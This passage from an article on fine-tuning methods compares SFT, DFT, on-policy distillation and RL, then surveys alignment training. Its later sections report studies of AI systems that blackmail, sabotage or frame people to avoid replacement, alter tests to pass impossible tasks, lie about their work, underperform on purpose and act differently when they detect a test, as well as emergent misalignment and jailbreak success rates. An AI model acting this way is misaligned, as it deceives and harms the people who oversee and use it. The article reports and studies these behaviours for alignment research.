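∇ log π(y\*|x) = E[ 1{y = y\*} / π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

The symbol 1{y = y\*} is 1 if the answer matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise. SFT is therefore equivalent to RL with a reward that is zero unless the answer exactly copies the demonstration, and that is larger the less likely the model was to write that answer. The same holds for single tokens. A demonstration token with probability 0.5 gets a reward of 2, and one with probability 0.001 gets a reward of 1,000.

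Wu and colleagues blame this reward for SFT's poor generalisation. Their correction multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, so that every demonstration token earns a reward of 1:

loss = − Σₜ sg(π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)) · log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here sg, for "stop gradient", tells the training software to treat the weight as a fixed number. The change takes one line of code.

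A reward of 1,000 does not mean that SFT makes enormous updates, because the model would sample that token only once in 1,000 attempts. A network computes a raw score for each token before it turns the scores into probabilities. SFT pushes the demonstration token's score up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, and DFT by p(1 − p):

| Probability of the token | Reward in the RL form | Push from SFT | Push from DFT |
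|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

SFT pushes hardest on tokens the model did not expect, and DFT almost ignores them.

DFT also differs from SFT when demonstrations disagree. It raises the average probability of the demonstration tokens, whereas SFT raises their average log-probability. Suppose 60% of demonstrations continue with "so" and 40% with "thus". The SFT loss is lowest when the model matches those proportions. If the model writes "so" with probability q and "thus" otherwise, the average probability is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. DFT therefore trains the model towards always writing "so".

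### Gains in mathematics

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. These are the average scores:

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

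DFT also did better than SFT in programming. On the HumanEval benchmark, SFT lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 62.2 to 54.9, while DFT raised it to 67.7.

However, the mathematics comparison overstates DFT's advantage. Ordinary SFT on NuminaMath also did badly in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, and a loss that gives less weight to unlikely tokens has an obvious advantage on such uneven data. The researchers also sampled answers from the models' probabilities without favouring the most likely tokens. Under this setting, a model that has become more certain makes fewer random errors, even if its reasoning is no better.

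*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested DFT on instruction-tuned models using OpenR1-Math, another mathematics collection. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT raised the average mathematics score from 17.6 to 25.7, while DFT raised it only to 19.7. On two Qwen models, the methods scored within two points of each other. DFT also left all three models with a lower pass@k than before training, as expected from a loss that discourages variety.

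### When the unlikely tokens are the lesson

DFT gives unlikely tokens less weight, which must hurt when those tokens carry what the model is supposed to learn. If a demonstration states a fact the model has never seen, the model may give the key name a probability of 0.001, and DFT then pushes that probability up about a thousandth as hard as SFT does. Wu and colleagues found this weakness themselves on Natural Questions, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

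In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with a loss equivalent to DFT on tasks that varied in how familiar they were to the models. They measured familiarity by the average probability a model gave to the demonstration tokens before training. The puzzles in the last row use "figfonts", which draw large letters out of keyboard characters.

| Task and model | Average probability | SFT | Equivalent of DFT |
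|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Figfont puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0% |

In mathematics, they also trained with the ordinary SFT loss but left out every token with a probability below 0.2. The Qwen model then scored 38.2%, so the unlikely tokens seem to have caused the harm. Many of these tokens may have been arbitrary choices of wording. After DFT, the tokens to which Wu and colleagues' model gave the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let".

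A developer can measure the average probability before choosing a loss, but this average is only a rough guide. A single demonstration can contain both familiar algebra and an unfamiliar fact, and a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer.

### Less left for RL to gain

DFT takes its token weights from the model being trained, so they change as it learns. A token that starts with a high probability gets a large weight, so training raises its probability, which raises its weight further. A token that starts with a low probability gets a small weight and loses probability to competing tokens. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, observed this feedback loop in a model trained on medical questions. The tokens that were most probable at the start rose to near certainty, and the least probable fell towards zero.

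PriFT takes the weights from a frozen copy of the original model instead. In one version, it simply leaves out tokens that rank low in the original model's predictions and gives the rest equal weight. This takes one extra pass over the training data before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on NuminaMath with each method, then ran the same RL on each result:

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved in at least 1 of 16 attempts | Average accuracy after RL |
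|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 66.4 | – |
| SFT | 23.2 | 55.0 | 42.7 |
| DFT | 36.4 | 57.4 | 39.6 |
| PriFT | 39.2 | 65.6 | 47.7 |

DFT was 13 points ahead of SFT before RL and 3 points behind afterwards. RL added only 3.3 points to the DFT model, compared with 19.5 for SFT and 8.4 for PriFT. With a smaller Qwen model, DFT was still ahead of SFT after RL, by 35.2 to 32.2, but RL again added much less to the DFT model. This may partly be because DFT had already concentrated the model's sampling on fewer outputs, as RL also does. The loss of variety probably matters too, since RL needs some successful rollouts to reinforce.

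*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a KL penalty to DFT to keep the model near its starting point. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the penalty left average accuracy unchanged but raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 53.9% to 60.9%. Dynamic fine-tuning still needs demonstrations, and the model learns mainly from the parts to which it already assigns moderate probability, so none of these versions can teach much that was very improbable under the original model.

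### Imitating one's own checked answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own checked answers, needs no outside demonstrations. Wu and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They sampled four answers to each of 100,000 questions and kept about 140,000 correct ones. These are the average scores on the same five benchmarks:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT on NuminaMath solutions | 18.0 |
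| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 24.0 |
| GRPO | 32.0 |
| DFT on the model's own correct answers | 35.4 |

The model learned more from its own answers than from NuminaMath, and DFT on those answers did better than GRPO. The experiment used one small model and only four rollouts per question for GRPO, so it is weak evidence that DFT can replace RL in general.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain why imitating filtered answers works at all. They show that SFT on such data maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. Let μ be the policy that wrote the answers, and let the reward r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The RL objective, without a KL penalty, is the average over μ's answers of

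r(y) · π(y)/μ(y)

Any positive number z is at least 1 + log z, so this average is at least the average of

r(y) · (1 + log π(y) − log μ(y))

The only part that training can change is r(y) · log π(y), which is the negative of the SFT loss on the correct answers. SFT therefore raises a lower bound on the model's expected reward.

The lower bound equals the true objective only while π and μ agree. If training makes a correct answer twice as likely, the ratio is 2 but the bound counts it as 1.69. At a ratio of 10, the bound counts only 3.3. Further gains therefore add less and less to the bound as the model moves away from the source of its data. The bound starts out exact for a model's own answers, but it is usually loose for answers written by people. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the related point that training without wrong answers encourages the model to stay close to the policy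 that wrote the data, which limits its progress until it samples again.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to answers that have become more likely. Their method, importance-weighted SFT, scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the method as multiplying each token's log-probability by π/π₀, the ratio of its current to its reference probability, and keeping that ratio between 0.2 and 1.8. In the *Rotation-Preserving* tests, importance weighting improved on plain SFT in mathematics by less than one point on each of the three models.

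Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is limited by the quality of the verifier and the range of problems the model can already solve. Developers can also use it to preserve what a model has learned. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an SFT stage that taught a reasoning model to answer without a chain of thought when asked. To preserve the model's reasoning ability, Alibaba added chains of thought to the training data that the model had written itself, selected by rejection sampling.

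### The student writes and the teacher scores

On-policy distillation, the descendant of DAgger, replaces the verifier with a teacher model. A common version works as follows:

1. The student, which is the model in training, writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens. It does not have to write anything.
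3. Each token gets the reward log q − log p, where q is the teacher's probability and p the student's.
4. The student makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely, then writes new answers.

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is log 0.1, or −2.3. If the student gives it 0.2 and the teacher 0.8, the reward is log 4, or +1.4. When the two models agree, the reward is zero. The negative of this reward, averaged over the student's answers, is KL(student ‖ teacher). Some developers instead compare the two models' probabilities for every possible token, which gives a more precise signal but takes more memory.

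*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows how much more specific this feedback is than a single score for the whole answer. In one example, the student was asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher gave its lowest scores where the student began the phrases that led to the error. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed naturally from the text before it.

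The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares on-policy distillation with RL, starting from one 8-billion-parameter model that had already had SFT on teachers' answers:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

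Distillation did better than RL with a tenth of the computing, though that figure evidently leaves out the training of the teacher. According to the report, distillation, unlike RL, also widened the range of problems the model could solve. On each AIME test, the share of problems solved within 64 attempts rose by 3.3 percentage points, or one problem out of 30.

Thinking Machines Lab started from a model that had reached 60% on the 2024 AIME after SFT on 400,000 examples. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation brought it to 70%. The company extrapolated that SFT would have needed about 2 million examples to reach the same score. On that estimate, distillation took a ninth of the computing that SFT would have needed if the demonstrations already existed, and a thirtieth if the teacher model had to generate them first.

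In another experiment, the company trained a model with RL and used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up with the teacher in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for RL, and used 50 to 100 times less computing. The company suggests that RL uses most of its computing to find a good strategy, while distillation only has to pass it on.

On-policy distillation needs prompts but no answers, and it may not need many prompts. A student trained on 5,120 rollouts from a single mathematics problem came close to its teacher's AIME score. Repeated RL on one problem often just teaches a model to memorise the final answer, but distillation trained this student to match the teacher's predictions throughout each solution.

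### Old versions and specialists as teachers

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents, mixed with general chat data. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its IFEval score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the IFEval score to 83% and the company score to 41%.

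Ordinary SFT on a model's own answers did not protect its abilities in this way. When the company trained Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered samples, its ability to follow instructions declined at every practical learning rate. A finite batch never matches the model's probabilities exactly, so the first update changes the model slightly, and the remaining samples then come from an outdated version. In on-policy distillation, by contrast, the student generates new answers throughout training while the teacher stays fixed.

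In 2026, several developers used on-policy distillation to combine specialist models into one. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2, KAT-Coder-V2 and DeepSeek-V4, which had more than ten teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists. Each prompt goes to only one of them, so adding specialists does not increase the amount of scoring. Solar Open 2's developers rejected SFT on the specialists' answers because it would give the student no guidance in situations created by its own mistakes.

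### The teacher as the ceiling

A teacher with higher scores does not always help. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that RL had improved and used its pre-RL version as the teacher. The student lost all its gains from RL. When they instead used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell to about the same level. The two teachers evidently made nearly the same predictions on the student's text, so the student did not benefit from the larger one's higher scores.

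Teachers that had been through additional RL were much more useful, closing more of the gap between student and teacher in two model families than similar teachers without it. The student also has to produce answers that the teacher can usefully score. If it never uses the teacher's approach, no token of that approach receives a reward. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that doing SFT on the teacher's answers first could rescue runs that would otherwise fail. Alibaba used the same order for its smaller Qwen3 models. Li, Zuo and colleagues also found that the teacher's feedback became less reliable further into a long answer, which is a concern for agents that work over many turns.

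*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the most capable models have no better model to learn from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes training them on the change that RL made in a weaker teacher. Suppose RL raised a small teacher's probability for a useful step from 0.1 to 0.3, and the student already gives that step 0.5. Ordinary distillation would push the student down towards 0.3, but the change in the teacher suggests that the step deserves more weight.

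A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter teacher scored 64.5% on Knights and Knaves, puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and a 0.6-billion-parameter student scored higher. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the student scored below the teacher.

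In self-distillation, one copy of a model teaches another. The teacher copy sees something the student copy cannot, such as a worked solution, so the method needs solutions but no stronger model. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation made five reasoning models worse at competition mathematics. Accuracy fell by up to 17% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 60% to about 50%. A larger teacher improved such models when it scored their answers without seeing the solution, but showing it the solution reversed the gains.

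This is probably because a model with the solution in its prompt gives a low probability to phrases that express doubt or start a check. The student then learns to avoid these phrases, even though it doesn't have the solution. After this training, the models checked their work, backtracked and hedged less often, even after adjusting for answer length. Models that do not write long chains of thought benefited more reliably, perhaps because they had less of this behaviour to lose.

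## Deliberative alignment: demonstrations and rewards as guides to conduct

Most of the experiments so far used tasks with a right answer, or summaries that a judge could rank. Developers also use SFT and RL to teach conduct, such as when to refuse a request, or what an agent should do when it learns of a plan to replace it. These cases rarely have a right answer to check against, and the ones that matter most may look nothing like the training examples. How a model behaves in them depends on how much of the developer's intention a demonstration or a reward conveys.

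### What a demonstration leaves open

The same demonstrations can fit several different preferences. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), the demonstrations expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These choices could reflect a general preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or only a taste in cheese.

Before SFT, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained the cheese choices by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese data. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions.

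Bayes' rule suggests why more cheese data would not have settled the matter. If H₁ and H₂ are two possible values and D is the set of demonstrations, then

P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)] · [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

When both values predict the demonstrations equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and training leaves the odds unchanged. A neural network doesn't apply Bayes' rule exactly, but the SFT loss has the same limitation, because two models that give every demonstration the same probability have the same loss, even if they would act differently elsewhere.

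### What a reward conveys

A reward can guide training in situations for which nobody has written a good answer, but it depends on the information given to the scorer and the criteria the scorer uses.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with difficult conversations generated to train 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. The resulting model did better than one trained with the same amount of computing on only the usual data in 44 of 53 other tests of safety, honesty and helpfulness in health. After correcting for the number of tests, the team found 30 statistically significant improvements and 3 statistically significant declines.

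In a control run, the team used the same conversations as prompts but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This brought no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas the original reward had improved results on seven. The gains therefore came from the reward criteria rather than from the prompts alone.

The training also carried over to other subjects. When all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. But Jagadeesh and colleagues did not run SFT on good answers to the same conversations, so their results don't show that RL was necessary.

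### Deliberative alignment step by step

Deliberative alignment uses both methods to teach a written policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which summarises a paper by Guan and colleagues, describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models:

1. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives this model prompts that raise safety questions, together with the relevant part of the policy. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
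3. A reward model that can see the policy filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and runs SFT on what is left.
4. In RL, the same reward model, again with access to the policy, scores new answers.

The prompts in the third step omit the policy, so the model has to learn to recall it. In an example from OpenAI, a user writes a request in a simple letter-substitution code and tells the model not to reveal the decoded text. The user wants a payment method that the police cannot trace, to use for a pornographic website. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, recalls that the policy forbids helping people to break the law, and decides to refuse.

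The refusal alone would fit many rules, including "refuse anything in code" and "refuse anything about pornography". A demonstration that includes the chain of thought narrows these down because it also gives the reason for the refusal.

The reward in the last step applies to the answer. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, warns that rewarding the chain of thought could teach a model to conceal its reasoning.

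OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look suspicious. However, o1 also differed from those models in general reasoning ability, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

### Separating the two stages

OpenAI also tested the stages separately. According to the paper's introduction, which the Chinese blog post *LLMs之o3* reprints, SFT gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, and RL then refined that reasoning.

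*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) reports results for a similar recipe in models that process images. Its demonstrations show a model reflecting on its answer in the light of a policy. Across three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), the average share of safe answers was 43.9% before training, 81.6% after RL alone and 90.2% after SFT alone. On one of the jailbreaks, the share was 59.5% after RL alone, 90.5% after SFT alone and 97.0% after both.

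Rewards contributed more in an earlier OpenAI paper, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). SFT on answers that followed the rules, without the rule-based reward, improved safety only moderately. Training with the reward but without that SFT did well on safety but made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The content of the demonstrations may explain part of the difference in results, since the model can learn more from examples that include reflection on a policy.

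Safety demonstrations can also damage other abilities. In *R1-ACT* (2025), SFT on plain refusals made a reasoning model much safer but considerably worse at reasoning. Adding a short reasoning structure to the same kind of data preserved its reasoning ability, though the model then refused too many harmless requests. Adding 100 harmless examples largely corrected this. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) found damage to other abilities even when the demonstrations contained reasoning about safety guidelines. Its preferred method teaches the model to look up the rules when it needs them.

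Deliberative alignment has also had only partial success against deception. In 2025, researchers used it to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to lie about their work, underperform on purpose or hide that they had broken rules. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that this behaviour fell greatly across 26 kinds of test but did not disappear. Part of the improvement probably came from the models recognising that they were being tested, and later training on other abilities eroded the improvement. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces some of the unsafe behaviour that remains after deliberative alignment to the base model, and finds that it can persist after RL.

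### Right actions and the reasons for them

Anthropic compared demonstrations with and without good reasons more directly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used tests in which an agent can advance its goals by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples:

| Training examples | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
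|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and better reasoning | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

The second row is the most surprising, because the model improved only modestly even though the 10,000 or so examples closely resembled the tests and the assistant behaved well in all of them. To produce the examples in the third row, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about ethics and openness while it wrote its answers, then removed the instructions before SFT. Deliberative alignment uses the same technique. The reasoning here was an explanation that the user could read, because the model's hidden chain of thought was switched off.

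The advice examples were less like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only had to comment. They totalled only 3 million tokens, a tenth of the set in the second row, yet the model trained on them did best on a broader assessment of conduct. In the final rewriting, Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of including reasons from the effect of better answers in general.

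Kutasov and colleagues used SFT mostly because it let them try many datasets quickly. They report similar effects with the same prompts in RL with suitable rewards, which suggests that the content of the training mattered more than the method.

A developer can also explain the reasons in documents before giving any demonstrations, as in the cheese experiment. Li, Wichers and colleagues tried this with a policy about self-preservation, and tested whether agents would take harmful actions to avoid being replaced. They compared it with SFT on answers that included chains of thought, modelled on the SFT stage of deliberative alignment:

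| Model | Starting point | SFT with chains of thought | Documents, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The comparison leaves out deliberative alignment's RL stage. With many more demonstrations, SFT with chains of thought also matched the document-based method on Qwen3-32B, where both brought harmful actions close to zero. Training on documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of demonstrations a developer needs.

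The researchers also varied the policy. After training on bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules lowered this to 12%, and adding explanations of about the same length lowered it to 2%.

Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems is not always enough to improve a model's conduct, however. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training one copy of a model on 230,000 documents in which AI systems face a choice and act well. Another copy was trained on documents in which the systems act badly. The two copies differed on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, but after further training in reasoning, they showed no consistent difference in realistic conversations or agent tasks.

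This conflicts with Anthropic's results less than it may seem to. OpenAI's documents described fictional choices, while Anthropic's also set out the principles of its constitution. OpenAI also deliberately did no safety training after training on the documents, so the model had no demonstrations of good conduct to connect with them.

### When bad examples spread

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that bad examples in SFT can do a great deal of harm outside their own subject, whereas they would do little if SFT only memorised. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The resulting model also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans, although none of this was in the training data.

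According to Nature Asia's *人工知能*, a Japanese summary of the version published in Nature in January 2026, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

This effect was a strong but unwanted generalisation from SFT, and adding a harmless motive to the examples, such as a class on computer security, prevented it. The model still learned to write insecure code, but the examples no longer suggested an assistant that wants to harm its users. As in the cheese example, what the model learned from the same behaviour depended on the reason it could connect with that behaviour.

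Emergent misalignment spreads unevenly across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal states before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw bad answers afterwards. This fits the idea that SFT strengthens tendencies already present in the model.

An apparent fix for misalignment can also hide it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models trained on insecure code with a prompt telling them to be malicious. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to make the model associate its bad behaviour with the instruction. Without the prompt, the models usually seemed well behaved, but some harmless prompts that resembled the training context brought the misalignment back.

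Earlier RL may give some protection against harmful fine-tuning. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one that had been through their RL on good traits and one that had been through no RL. On a general test of misalignment, the first model's score fell by 0.08 and the second's by 0.36. The researchers point out that ordinary RL might have given the same protection.

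### When the reward can be gamed

RL can lead to bad conduct even when no demonstration shows it. Suppose a programming task is impossible, and in eight rollouts the model passes once by altering the tests and fails honestly seven times. If the grader doesn't detect the cheating, GRPO makes cheating more likely and honest failure less likely.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this kind of reward gaming in environments from the company's production training. They found that a model that learned to exploit its rewards also began to misbehave in other ways. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite this result, along with that of Betley and colleagues, as evidence that narrow misbehaviour can spread.

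Better demonstrations do not remove the flaw. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to game rewards in environments that encourage it. Rewarding good conduct elsewhere can help somewhat. In the experiment that used only health conversations, the score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, but the model still cheated a lot.

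A scorer can also judge behaviour poorly. When Kutasov and colleagues used the preference model from Anthropic's RL to choose demonstrations for the dilemmas, the results were worse than when they only removed examples of bad behaviour. They think the preference model was poor at judging how an agent should behave in such a situation, as Claude itself was at the time.

### Generalisation and variety

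Kirk and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of the two methods in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They found that RL on human preferences generalised better than SFT to new kinds of input, but produced less varied answers. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also describes models trained on human preferences with RL as good at handling new prompts but low in variety. It adds that their probabilities can become a less reliable guide to how often they are right.

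Later work has qualified the first finding more than the second. Hou and colleagues showed that, in mathematics, SFT can generalise about as well as RL when its data are good enough. Studies have repeatedly found the loss of variety, including in RL with verifiers.

The RL objective explains part of this loss. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. The optimal policy gives the first answer exp(0.1/β) times as often as the second. This ratio is 2.7 at β = 0.1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.01, so a small difference in score can almost eliminate the second answer. SFT on equal numbers of both answers would keep them equally common.

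This can be useful or harmful for conduct. A developer wants the model to stop giving instructions for making a weapon, but may want it to keep offering several reasonable views on a moral question. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) examines a related loss, in which prompts become less able to steer a model towards different perspectives.

### Demonstrations first, rewards first, or both

Much as in mathematics, the reason to start with demonstrations is that GRPO needs some good rollouts to reinforce. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) supplied safe reference answers during RL on Qwen3-8B, and the share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 24% to 50%. *Adaptive Safe Context Learning* found that RL alone left a safety gap of more than ten percentage points in models of three sizes.

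Some evidence also favours starting with rewards. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that safety demonstrations brought uneven improvements, harmed reasoning and worked poorly across model families. Jagadeesh and colleagues achieved broad improvements with RL without first training on documents about good conduct. Starting with rewards probably suits a model that already behaves well fairly often.

The best evidence favours combining demonstrations with rewards. When Kutasov and colleagues ran RL on several versions of a small Claude model, the benefits of earlier training on documents and high-quality demonstrations persisted, and the final models were better than with RL alone. But no study has yet directly compared OpenAI's reward-based approach with Anthropic's emphasis on reasons, as The Decoder notes in *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*.

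Combining supervised fine-tuning with RL does not necessarily provide two independent safeguards. In deliberative alignment, the same reward model selects the demonstrations and then scores the RL answers, so a mistake it fails to detect can pass through both stages. Both stages depend on the same written policy. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the method teaches models to follow written rules well, but argues that it cannot make up for rules that are wrong or incomplete. A developer would need an outside check, such as people who judge the model's conduct without relying on the policy.
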